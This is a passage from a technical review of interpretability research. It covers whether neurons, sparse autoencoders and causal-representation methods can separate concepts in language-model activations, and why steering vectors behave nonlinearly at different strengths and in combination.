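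The two accounts predict different results for small networks. If superposition is the main cause of mixing, neurons in smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions instead responded to broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

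These versions had design changes originally meant to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original network, but 99–100% were after the changes, with the same model size and training data. This is strong evidence that a lack of room didn't cause the mixing in InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models, which have many more concepts to store.

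People can also find a chain of related ideas between almost any two concepts. Seeing a neuron respond to "diy" at an intermediate stage of training is better evidence than finding a plausible link afterward. Predicting the neuron's next meaning before it appeared would be even stronger evidence.

### Judging neurons by what they add

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) studies both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. It uses a tool called the J-lens. A lens converts activations into something people can read, usually a set of likely tokens (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*).

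One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Those topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both. An earlier automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is more relevant to steering than the number of things that activate the neuron, because the neuron's output vector w is fixed. If w promoted two unrelated concepts, steering with it would promote both.

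The 1% figure doesn't rule out neurons that represent one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since a neuron's activation can't be both at once. The figure also depends on how one defines a concept. The "John" neuron represents one concept if a concept is a word, but two if a concept is the person or thing the word refers to.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that the choice of layer may matter less than expected when steering with a neuron's output vector.

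### Clean neurons can still write overlapping directions

Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, concepts could still overlap in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be orthogonal.

One neuron might detect only formality and have the output vector (1, 0), while another detects only politeness and has the output vector (0.6, 0.8). The two concepts are separate in the neurons' activations. But once the neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, the concepts' directions have a cosine of 0.6, as in the original example, so projecting onto the formality direction would again pick up some politeness.

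Adding the outputs can also lose information. If a third neuron detected diplomatic letters and had the output vector (1.6, 0.8), it would contribute the same vector as the first two neurons combined. Later layers couldn't distinguish the two cases from these contributions alone. The overlap is greatest when a neuron's two poles represent unrelated concepts, because their output vectors then point in exactly opposite directions, and an increase in one concept would look like a decrease in the other.

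One concept can also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

This affects steering vectors made from a difference of means. Suppose formality depends on two neurons, one for legal prose with the output vector (1, 0) and one for formal letters with the output vector (0.6, 0.8). Each has an activation of 1 on its own kind of text and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the formal prompts are legal prose and 20% are letters, the estimated formality vector is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.92, 0.16). With the proportions reversed, it is (0.68, 0.64). The cosine between the two estimates is only 0.83, even though each neuron responds only to its own kind of text and every prompt labeled formal is formal.

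Attention layers also add to the residual stream, so clean MLP neurons don't make directions in it separable. They do make concepts easier to read from the neurons' own activations.

### Steering with a neuron's output vector

One way to steer with a neuron is to multiply its activation n by a number s, as Arora and colleagues did. This changes the neuron's contribution by (s − 1)nw, which has no effect where n is 0, so it mainly changes texts in which the neuron is already active. The other way is to add w as an ordinary steering vector, whatever the neuron's activation is.

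Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neuron output vectors as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the tokens they promoted. The output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, without additional training or labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

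This is good evidence that some neurons provide useful steering vectors. It doesn't show that these vectors change only one concept, because trained steering vectors can have side effects too. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a context-dependent steering vector w, which the model adds only when the text activates the neuron. Adding w to every token removes that restriction, so w may have effects that it doesn't have in normal use.

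The researcher also has to choose the right pole. The "John" neuron promotes "John" through its negative pole, so adding −w makes "John" more likely and adding w makes it less likely. Neither vector is suitable for steering the model toward text about password cracking.

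## The view that separation depends on how concepts vary in the data

Supporters of a fourth view argue that researchers can separate two concepts only if the data show one changing without the other. The earlier views are instead about whether a model keeps its concepts in separate directions, in overlapping features or in neurons.

The view comes from causal representation learning, the study of when hidden causes can be recovered from observations. A photograph, for example, depends on the lighting and on the positions and colors of objects, but a computer receives only pixels. Researchers look for what must be true of the photographs, or of the process that produced them, for the pixels to determine those causes. With language models, the hidden causes are concepts and the observations are activations.

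### Why a good fit is not enough

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors, and let c be the list of concept values, so that h = Ac. For any invertible matrix L,

h = Ac = (AL)(L⁻¹c)

The columns of AL are a second set of representation vectors, and L⁻¹c is a second set of concept values. Together, they fit every activation exactly as well as the originals, so collecting more activations doesn't help distinguish between them.

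In the earlier example, a_F = (1, 0), a_P = (0.6, 0.8), and a text with formality 2 and politeness 1 had the activation (2.6, 0.8). One choice of L replaces a_F with a_F + a_P = (1.6, 0.8) and keeps a_P. The text then has the values 2 and −1, since 2 × (1.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). For every text, the first value is still the true formality. A researcher who checked it against labels would find a perfect match and might call (1.6, 0.8) the formality vector. But steering with it would raise politeness as much as formality.

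Autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations have the same problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that inserting any invertible transformation after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the error unchanged. A feature that represents speech in one solution may therefore blend speech and music in another with the same error.

Requiring concepts to vary independently doesn't always single out one description of the data. Suppose formality and politeness are independent and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. Their sum and difference are then also independent, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

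Bell curves are a special case when the mixing is linear. When it can be nonlinear, the problem is general. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that infinitely many solutions then fit equally well, and Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for neural networks that try to give each hidden cause its own coordinate. Neither result makes recovery hopeless. They imply that a method that does recover the causes must rely on something besides a good fit to unlabeled data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list three possible sources:

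- Interventions, in which someone changes a hidden cause and records the data before and after.
- Natural variation, such as data from several settings or moments in which the causes vary differently.
- Assumptions about the causes or how they mix, for example that only a few causes change at a time.

Most recovery theorems combine at least two of these. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal a difference, but a magnet will. Descriptions that no available test can tell apart form an equivalence class, and each new kind of evidence can make the class smaller.

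How separate concepts need to be depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that a linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change to the activations. They also hypothesize that steering may only require a group of related concepts to be separate from the rest, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires every concept in the group to be separate.

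### What a model's probabilities determine

A model's output probabilities rule out some descriptions of its activations. Park and colleagues noted that an invertible linear change to the last layer's activations leaves the probabilities the same if a matching change to the unembedding vectors undoes it. Conversely, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) ask in *All or None* how much two models' activations can differ if both models give every next token the same probability after every text.

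Earlier work showed that two models with the same number of dimensions and the same probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear transformation if both meet a diversity condition. The condition is that the activations and the differences between unembedding vectors each span the whole space.

Marconato and colleagues drop both requirements. The probabilities depend only on dot products between activations and differences of unembedding vectors, so some parts of these vectors may have no effect. They prove that two models have the same probabilities exactly when the parts that do have an effect differ only by a linear transformation. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

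It follows that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none of them. For example, suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" follows each text. In some models, the part of the activation after the question that decides between "yes" and "no" may be a linear function of the activation after the text alone. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then predict the model's answer. If this relationship holds in one model and involves only the parts of the activations that affect probabilities, it holds in every model with the same probabilities.

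Parallel differences between word pairs are less reliable. Suppose activations have three coordinates but the third is always 0. The unembedding difference for "easy" and "easiest" might be (1, 0, 5), and for "lucky" and "luckiest" (2, 0, −3). These differences aren't parallel, but they affect the probabilities as if they were (1, 0) and (2, 0). A model with only two dimensions could assign the same probabilities to every text and have perfectly parallel differences, so a researcher could find the parallel pattern in one model and not in the other.

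The theorem may help explain why similar linear patterns turn up in many language models, but it doesn't predict which patterns will appear. It also applies only to models that share a vocabulary and assign identical probabilities. Two real models trained on the same text never match exactly, and the theorem doesn't establish that a near match is enough.

Even under ideal conditions, a model's probabilities determine its representations only up to an invertible linear change, the matrix L from earlier. Someone who knew all the probabilities could therefore still describe the representations in a way that mixes formality with politeness.

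### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) propose the sparse shift autoencoder, which uses pairs of texts to try to remove this last ambiguity. The pairs need no labels and can differ in several concepts at once. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in opinion, color and texture, but have the same shape and object.

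Subtracting one activation from the other removes everything that the two texts share:

Δh = Δc_1 a_1 + … + Δc_v a_v

Δc_k is the change in concept k, and v is the number of concepts that change in at least one pair. Even if a model has more concepts than dimensions, the concepts that change within pairs may be few enough to recover.

A linear encoder turns Δh into v coordinates, and a linear decoder rebuilds Δh from them. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this network has no ReLU, and in the theory it has no more features than dimensions. Training minimizes the squared error while limiting the average number of coordinates that aren't 0. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

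1. Linearity: activations have the form h = Ac.
2. Injectivity: different changes in the varying concepts always produce different values of Δh. There must be at least as many dimensions as varying concepts.
3. Span: the changes point in enough directions to fill a v-dimensional space. Two concepts that always changed in the same proportion would break this assumption.
4. Variety: for any concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must include a change in every other concept, though not all in one pair. When several concepts change together, their proportions must also vary continuously.

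Under the first three assumptions, an autoencoder that rebuilds Δh perfectly has the decoder columns AL, where A now contains only the varying concepts' vectors and L is some invertible matrix. Any column could therefore still be a mixture of those vectors. The fourth assumption and the limit on nonzero coordinates together rule this out. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that if the limit equals the true average number of changing concepts, the columns are the true representation vectors, apart from their order and scale, because any mixing would raise the average number of nonzero coordinates above the limit.

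For example, suppose there are two concepts and three equally common kinds of change: concept 1 alone, concept 2 alone, and both in varying proportions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the coordinates (x, y) of a change into ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2). A change of (3, 0), which is in concept 1 alone, becomes about (2.1, −2.1). The table counts nonzero coordinates for the true axes, the rotated axes, and a pair in which only the second axis is mixed.

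| Change | True axes | Rotated axes | Axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Concept 2 alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both, in varying proportions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4/3 | 2 | 5/3 |

The true axes need the fewest coordinates. But if joint changes always raise both concepts by the same amount, the axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) need only one coordinate for a joint change, which lowers their average to 4/3. They then fit as well as the true axes, and the data give no way to tell that the second axis is a mixture.

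If the concepts always change together but in varying proportions, describing almost any change takes two coordinates whichever axes are used, so no pair of axes is better than another. If the proportion is fixed instead, all the changes lie along one line, and one can't tell from the data that there are two concepts.

The method can sometimes recover one of two entangled concepts but not the other, and this in-between case is probably common in practice. Suppose formality sometimes changes alone, but politeness never changes without formality. The method then recovers the formality vector, because any other choice would need an extra coordinate when formality changes alone. But it can add any amount of formality to the politeness vector without needing extra coordinates, so the politeness vector isn't recoverable.

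These conditions are much milder than those for ordinary SAEs, where Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires that any two features rarely appear together. Here, concepts can be strongly correlated, and all but one can change in every pair, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays the same.

But the theorem assumes unlimited data without noise. If formality and politeness change together in 98% of pairs and each changes alone in 1%, the true axes need 1.98 coordinates on average and the rotated axes need 2. A little noise in the activations could hide a difference that small. Researchers also have to guess the limit, because nobody knows the true average number of changing concepts in ordinary text.

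The training procedure also differs from the theorem. Gradient descent can't minimize a count of nonzero coordinates, so Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues limit the sum of the coordinates' absolute values instead. This can lead to a mixture of concepts even where minimizing the count would recover the true ones. If the representation vectors are orthogonal, all axes have length 1, and each change is of size 1, the true axes give a sum of 1 when one concept changes and 2 when both rise together, while the rotated axes give about 1.41 in both cases. The rotated axes therefore have the smaller average sum if both concepts rise together in more than about 41% of pairs.

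### How well sparse shift autoencoders work

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. For their main score, they matched each concept with a learned coordinate and averaged the correlations across these pairs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. The table below shows the results for Gemma. The middle column gives the best score among four ordinary SAEs on each dataset, and the last column gives the score of a linear probe trained with concept labels.

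| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words that differ in gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, which can change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, at most one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
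| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Short biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The largest advantage is on correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. But each pair in that dataset changed at most one concept, which is the easiest case for the method. This result therefore shows that correlation across texts does little harm when concepts change separately within pairs, but not what happens when they usually change together.

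The advantage on the four real datasets is small. For refusal, it is well within the variation between training runs, and for the biographies the score varied by about ±0.21. Labeled probes did better on all four datasets, by a wide margin on three. So a researcher who has labels for the target concept would have little reason to prefer this method for reading that concept.

To test steering, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared each learned vector with the difference between two texts that differed only in the target concept. Methods with higher recovery scores generally produced vectors closer to that difference. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations also transferred to words for household objects. Vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on the household-object words.

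They also steered Gemma on prompts about stereotypically male jobs, such as one beginning with the CEO of a startup, and counted the pronouns in the output. The learned gender vector produced mostly female pronouns at a steering strength of 1, while an ordinary SAE vector needed a greater strength. This is good evidence that the vector affects gender, but not that it affects only gender, because counting pronouns doesn't measure other changes.

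They also found that giving the autoencoder more features than there were varying concepts substantially lowered its recovery score but improved its steering. Perhaps a few partly redundant features for a concept include a better steering vector than a single feature would provide. If so, good steering doesn't require separating every concept, at least on this measure.

Whether injectivity is plausible also depends on how the pairs are chosen. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that researchers can pair texts at random from an existing dataset. Two texts from a narrow dataset may differ in only a few ways, but two random sentences from Wikipedia can differ in subject, tone, length, tense and much else, so almost every concept varies in some pair. There may then be more varying concepts than dimensions, which would violate the injectivity assumption that using differences was meant to make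 plausible.

### Several datasets instead of pairs

Researchers can also get the necessary variation from datasets that favor different concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept with a given value as a flat region of the space of hidden variables, such as a line or a plane. In the two-dimensional example, the exact formality probe is (1, −0.75), and the activations of texts with formality 2 have a dot product of 2 with it. These activations lie on the line through (2, 0) and (2.6, 0.8), along which politeness changes but formality doesn't.

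The data consist of one general dataset and several filtered ones. Each filtered dataset favors texts near a particular value of one or more concepts, with Gaussian noise because filters are imperfect. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each filter uses. For every two concepts, at least one filter must use the first and not the second. The filters and their values must also differ enough for certain equations to have a unique solution.

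Under these conditions, Rajendran and colleagues prove that the data determine the value of every filtered concept in every text, apart from order, scale and a constant shift. This holds even if the process that turns hidden variables into observations is highly nonlinear, as long as it is smooth and never gives two sets of hidden values the same result. Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets, while many earlier results required about as many datasets as there were hidden dimensions. Learning five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions would take about seven datasets instead of about a thousand.

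The reduction comes from recovering only the concepts that the filters use. The theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of the others, so they can remain mixed with one another. In simulations with two to four target concepts, a neural network trained to distinguish the filtered datasets from the general one recovered the concepts with average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98.

Rajendran and colleagues use the same picture to explain why difference of means can steer well. True answers lie near one plane and false answers near a parallel plane. If the pairs are diverse, differences along the planes should cancel in the average, leaving a vector perpendicular to them. This is a geometric version of the earlier requirement that the two sets of prompts match on average in every other concept, but the two agree only when the concepts' directions are orthogonal. In the two-dimensional example, balanced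 pairs give the correct formality vector, (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to the line of constant formality.

They then steered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model toward truthful answers. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, accuracy was 25.7% without steering, 27.0% with probe weights and 28.8% with a mean difference. Their method, which gives more weight to training pairs that resemble the current question, reached 29.5%. It also changed the model's output probabilities more than the other methods did. The experiment involves only one concept, so it can't test the theorem about separating several.

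### Concepts that change what a model does

The methods above look for concepts that vary across texts, whether or not they influence the model. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for concepts that change a particular model behavior.

Their main example asks a model whether the subject of a short biography earns six figures. Suppose it usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for occupations with medium incomes it answers yes more often for men than for women. The answers then fall into four groups: high income, medium-income men, medium-income women and low income. The two middle groups differ only in gender, while changing the occupation alone can move a biography from the high-income group to the low-income one.

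A concept differentiates two groups if changing it is necessary and sufficient to move some examples from one group to the other. Goyal and colleagues assume that each concept is the only one that differentiates at least one pair of groups, and that the log-probability of each group is a linear function of the concepts, up to a term that all groups share. They prove that predicting the groups recovers the concepts up to linear mixing and a constant shift, and that requiring single-concept differences between groups removes the mixing. The proof has the same two steps as the one for sparse shift autoencoders, but uses groups of behavior instead of pairs of texts.

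Simulations show how much the second step contributes. In one test with two concepts and dense nonlinear mixing, an ordinary autoencoder and Goyal and colleagues' method both scored 1.0 for how much information they kept about the concepts, but the autoencoder scored 0 for how well it separated them, while Goyal and colleagues' method scored 0.90. Someone with labels could have read both concepts from the autoencoder, but none of its coordinates corresponded to a single concept.

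Because the method focuses on behavior, it doesn't need to recover every concept in the model, but it can't find a concept that never changes the behavior on its own. If gender affected the answers only in combination with occupation, the main assumption would fail. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the assumption for their real example, in which Llama-3.1-8B refuses some requests.

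The next table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | Where the evidence comes from | Main requirement | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues | A model's probabilities for every text | Exactly the same probabilities and vocabulary | The part of the activations that affects the probabilities, up to a linear mixture |
| Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues | Pairs of texts | Each concept sometimes stays the same while others change | Representation vectors, up to order and scale |
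| Rajendran and colleagues | A general dataset and several filtered ones | For every two concepts, some filter uses the first and not the second | Concept values, up to order, scale and a constant shift |
| Goyal and colleagues | Groups of model behavior | Each concept alone separates some pair of groups | Values of the concepts that affect the behavior, up to order and scale |

The last three methods all require concepts to vary separately in some way. They differ in whether the variation must come from the writers of the texts, the person who filters the datasets, or the model's behavior. A researcher can take a steering vector directly from a sparse shift autoencoder's decoder. The other methods recover values, and converting these into vectors takes another step.

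### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Correctly recovering a concept, like probing for it accurately, doesn't show that the model uses it. Sparse shift autoencoders learn only from naturally occurring activations, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that even a unique answer from such data is only observational evidence.

They apply this idea to interpretability in general, using three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Their rule is that evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

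| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal here | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the change works on new attacks |
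| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if the activation had been different? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work for other requests |

Most evidence about steering is at the second level. If adding v makes a model refuse more often, v can be used to influence refusal, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses v to represent refusal. The vector might mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that ordinary text never triggers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works in new settings, affects a limited part of the computation and combines predictably with other changes.

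They consider the third level very hard to reach, because it requires a model of what would have stayed the same. This seems too pessimistic about simple cases. A language model's computation is fully visible, and a researcher can rerun the same request with the same random token choices and one altered activation. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder, such as what the model would have written if it had represented the request as harmless. Answering that requires changing the representation of harmlessness and nothing else, which is possible only if harmlessness can be separated from other concepts.

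Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. About 54% of the claims had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method reached, or 47% if they excused some conventional phrases. The figure measures wording more than error. For instance, they counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something. They also relied on language models to rate the claims, and the models' ratings agreed only moderately with one another. They say the result isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable.

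### Why require guarantees if a method works?

Steering vectors can induce refusal and probes can detect sentiment without proof that they have found the right concept, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that success on the examples tested may not carry over to others. Some edits to a model's knowledge fail when someone rephrases the question, and some probes fail on new kinds of text. With a recovery theorem, researchers know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training texts, the recovered vector may contain both. A researcher can then predict, before anyone deploys the vector, that it may fail on positive reviews of an unfamiliar kind of product.

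Nanda and colleagues (2025) prefer a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose test tasks that resemble their ultimate goal and judge methods by the results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail on the real goal. This is a fair point about narrow tests, but a varied set of tests can rule out many such explanations without a theorem.

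In practice, the assumptions behind a guarantee can also be as hard to check as its conclusion. To confirm that formality sometimes changes while politeness stays the same, a researcher has to measure both. This is feasible for concepts that people can name and label, but then the researcher can also balance the prompts and use a difference of means. An unsupervised method is most useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label, and nobody can check directly whether those vary separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that researchers have yet to test whether their framework can predict failures in advance.

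## The view that linear structure should not be relied on

The recovery theorem for sparse shift autoencoders assumes that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. The other views use similar sums, whether the vectors come from word pairs, SAE features or neurons. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues against building on this assumption. Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure and that linear probes and steering often work, but thinks researchers now treat linearity as an established fact. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* had already urged researchers in 2024 to look beyond linear methods.

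### Addition and scaling

Hewitt tests two principles that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024:

- Composition as addition: when a text involves several concepts, the model adds their vectors. Informal feedback, for example, gets the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.
- Intensity as scaling: the stronger or more certain a concept is, the longer its vector. A text that is probably but not clearly about Monday gets a shorter Monday vector.

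Both principles are built into the sum h = c_1 a_1 + … + c_m a_m, where the plus signs express addition and the values c_k express scaling. If they also hold for steering, doubling α should give more of the same concept, and adding v_1 + v_2 should give both concepts. A researcher could then find out what a vector does at one strength and reuse it at other strengths or alongside other vectors.

### One direction, four tasks

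In the first of two experiments, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength steered the model toward only one of four tasks, with a different task for each strength. One task was to write responses that a language model would classify as negative in sentiment, given prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly trip to a shop. Training maximized a "KL-regularized likelihood", which rewards making the desired responses more probable and penalizes shifting the model's probabilities too far from a reference.

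This result contradicts the assumption that scaling a steering vector scales the intensity of the concept it represents. If the vector v represented negative sentiment, a larger coefficient α should have made the responses more negative, but it produced a different behavior.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. This contradicts the assumption that adding vectors combines their effects, which predicts a response that fits both original tasks.

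Because later layers are nonlinear, doubling the steering strength can replace one behavior with another. Let x be an activation's projection onto the steering direction. A layer with ReLUs can compute ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 2. It can also compute ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 when x is 1 and 1 when x is 2. If each result triggers a different behavior when it is 1, raising x from 1 to 2 turns off the first behavior and turns on the second.

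Three ReLUs are enough for the second experiment. Let x and y be the projections onto two orthogonal steering vectors of length 1:

| Vector added | ReLU(x − y), triggers task 1 | ReLU(y − x), triggers task 2 | ReLU(x + y − 1), triggers task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v_1 + v_2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hewitt shows that such vectors exist in common language models and for ordinary steering goals. The experiments don't show how often addition and scaling fail for vectors that weren't trained to break them. In other experiments, the effects of some pairs of SAE features added almost perfectly.

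### How strength changes the output

The final softmax alone can also make outputs switch along a single direction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyze a model that is linear up to the final softmax and find that most tokens still become more likely and then less likely as the steering strength α increases.

In one theoretical analysis of steering, each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context that shares its concept. The language model can give each context any activation, and it has learned every next-token probability perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means.

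Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the contexts with the target concept, minus its average after the contexts without it. Because the model is linear, steering adds αM(z) to the token's score, apart from a constant that all tokens share. Its new probability is therefore

P_α(z | x) = P(z | x) exp(αM(z)) / Σ P(z′ | x) exp(αM(z′)), where the sum runs over every token z′

A token's probability rises with α as long as its M(z) is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average grows with α because steering shifts probability toward tokens with high M. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise, peak and then fall, while those of the tokens with the highest M keep rising and those of the tokens with the lowest M keep falling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, among tokens that peak, those outside the target concept peak at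 a lower α than those inside it.

Suppose the target concept is sadness and there are only three possible next words. "The" is outside the concept and has M = 0, while "sad" has M = 2 and "miserable" has M = 3.

| α | "the" | "sad" | "miserable" | Sadness words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
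| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. Steering has little effect at first, then a large one, and then little again because almost no probability is left to gain. After that, a higher α mostly concentrates probability on a few words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest the best strengths lie between these extremes, where the concept is likely but several words remain probable. The peaks also depend on the context, so no single α is best for every prompt. The researchers confirmed the theory's predictions in tests on eleven language models, although real texts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words.

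The table is relevant to Hewitt's first experiment. One direction makes "the" the most likely word at α = 1, "sad" at α = 2 and "miserable" at α = 3, even though every word's score changes at a constant rate. The most likely word changes only because it depends on how the words' scores compare with one another.

Competition could also explain the second experiment. Suppose v_1 raises the score of output A by 20 and of output C by 15, while v_2 raises the score of B by 20 and of C by 15. If all three start with equal scores, v_1 makes A about 148 times as likely as C, and v_2 does the same for B. Adding both vectors raises A and B by 20 each but C by 30, so C becomes far more likely than either. The vectors' effects on the scores add exactly in this example. Each vector also raised C's score, but this was hidden when they were used separately because each raised A or B more.

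Hewitt's results therefore refute a simple account of what steering does to outputs, but they don't prove that the model fails to represent concepts as a sum. It isn't clear that competition is the right explanation, though. Negative sentiment is a property of a whole response, and a response can often be negative and also fit another task. Measuring the log-odds between responses at many steering strengths could test this explanation. A constant rate of change would point to competition, while sharp bends would point to nonlinear processing in later layers.

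In either case, someone using a steering vector may not be able to predict its effect at one strength from its effect at another.

### Are the trained vectors natural?

A defender of linearity can reply that gradient descent searches thousands of dimensions for any vector that works. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce whole sentences, so it may not be surprising that one vector can encode four behaviors. The defender would say that Hewitt's vectors produce these behaviors without corresponding to features the network uses, whereas differences of means and SAE features do correspond to such features.

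Hewitt sees no reason to call averages of activations more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. Hewitt argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Trained vectors also steer better in AxBench's results. Hewitt invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

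Better steering is weak evidence that a vector is natural, because a vector could steer well by exploiting the network. It might be more promising to define a vector as natural if ordinary texts that differ in one concept have activations that differ by roughly that vector. This is close to the definition of a representation vector, and Hewitt's vectors might well not meet it. But many vectors that people use for steering might not meet it either, including differences of means from unbalanced prompts.

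SAE features don't provide an easy standard either. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested whether decomposing a steering vector into SAE features recovers the feature for its concept, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The steering vectors may not represent their concepts, or the SAE may decompose them poorly. SAEs are trained on ordinary activations, and most can't give a feature a negative value. A steering vector is often a difference between activations, so it can contain negative amounts of many features.

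### Linear sometimes, or linear enough to rely on

Hewitt's experiments count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are directions, but Hewitt acknowledges that they don't refute the weak version. Hewitt mainly argues against an intermediate belief, that linearity is regular enough to depend on when interpreting a model or making it safe.

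Evidence that one concept is represented linearly doesn't carry over easily to another concept, dataset or model. Lee and colleagues describe how GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one test of analogies such as king and queen but less than 30% on a larger test. They also cite a study of two language models that found linear representations for relations common in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Even a single label, such as gender, can cover different concepts. One study compares "king" with "queen", while another looks at which gender a model associates with nurses.

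Yet many papers assume linearity to justify their methods. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

### Circles and onions

Earlier counterexamples are milder than Hewitt's. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If the circle has a radius of 1, day number k has the coordinates

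(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Linear probes can read both coordinates because each is a projection. They can also pick out a single day. Monday's position has a dot product of 1 with itself and about 0.62 with Sunday's and Tuesday's, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day.

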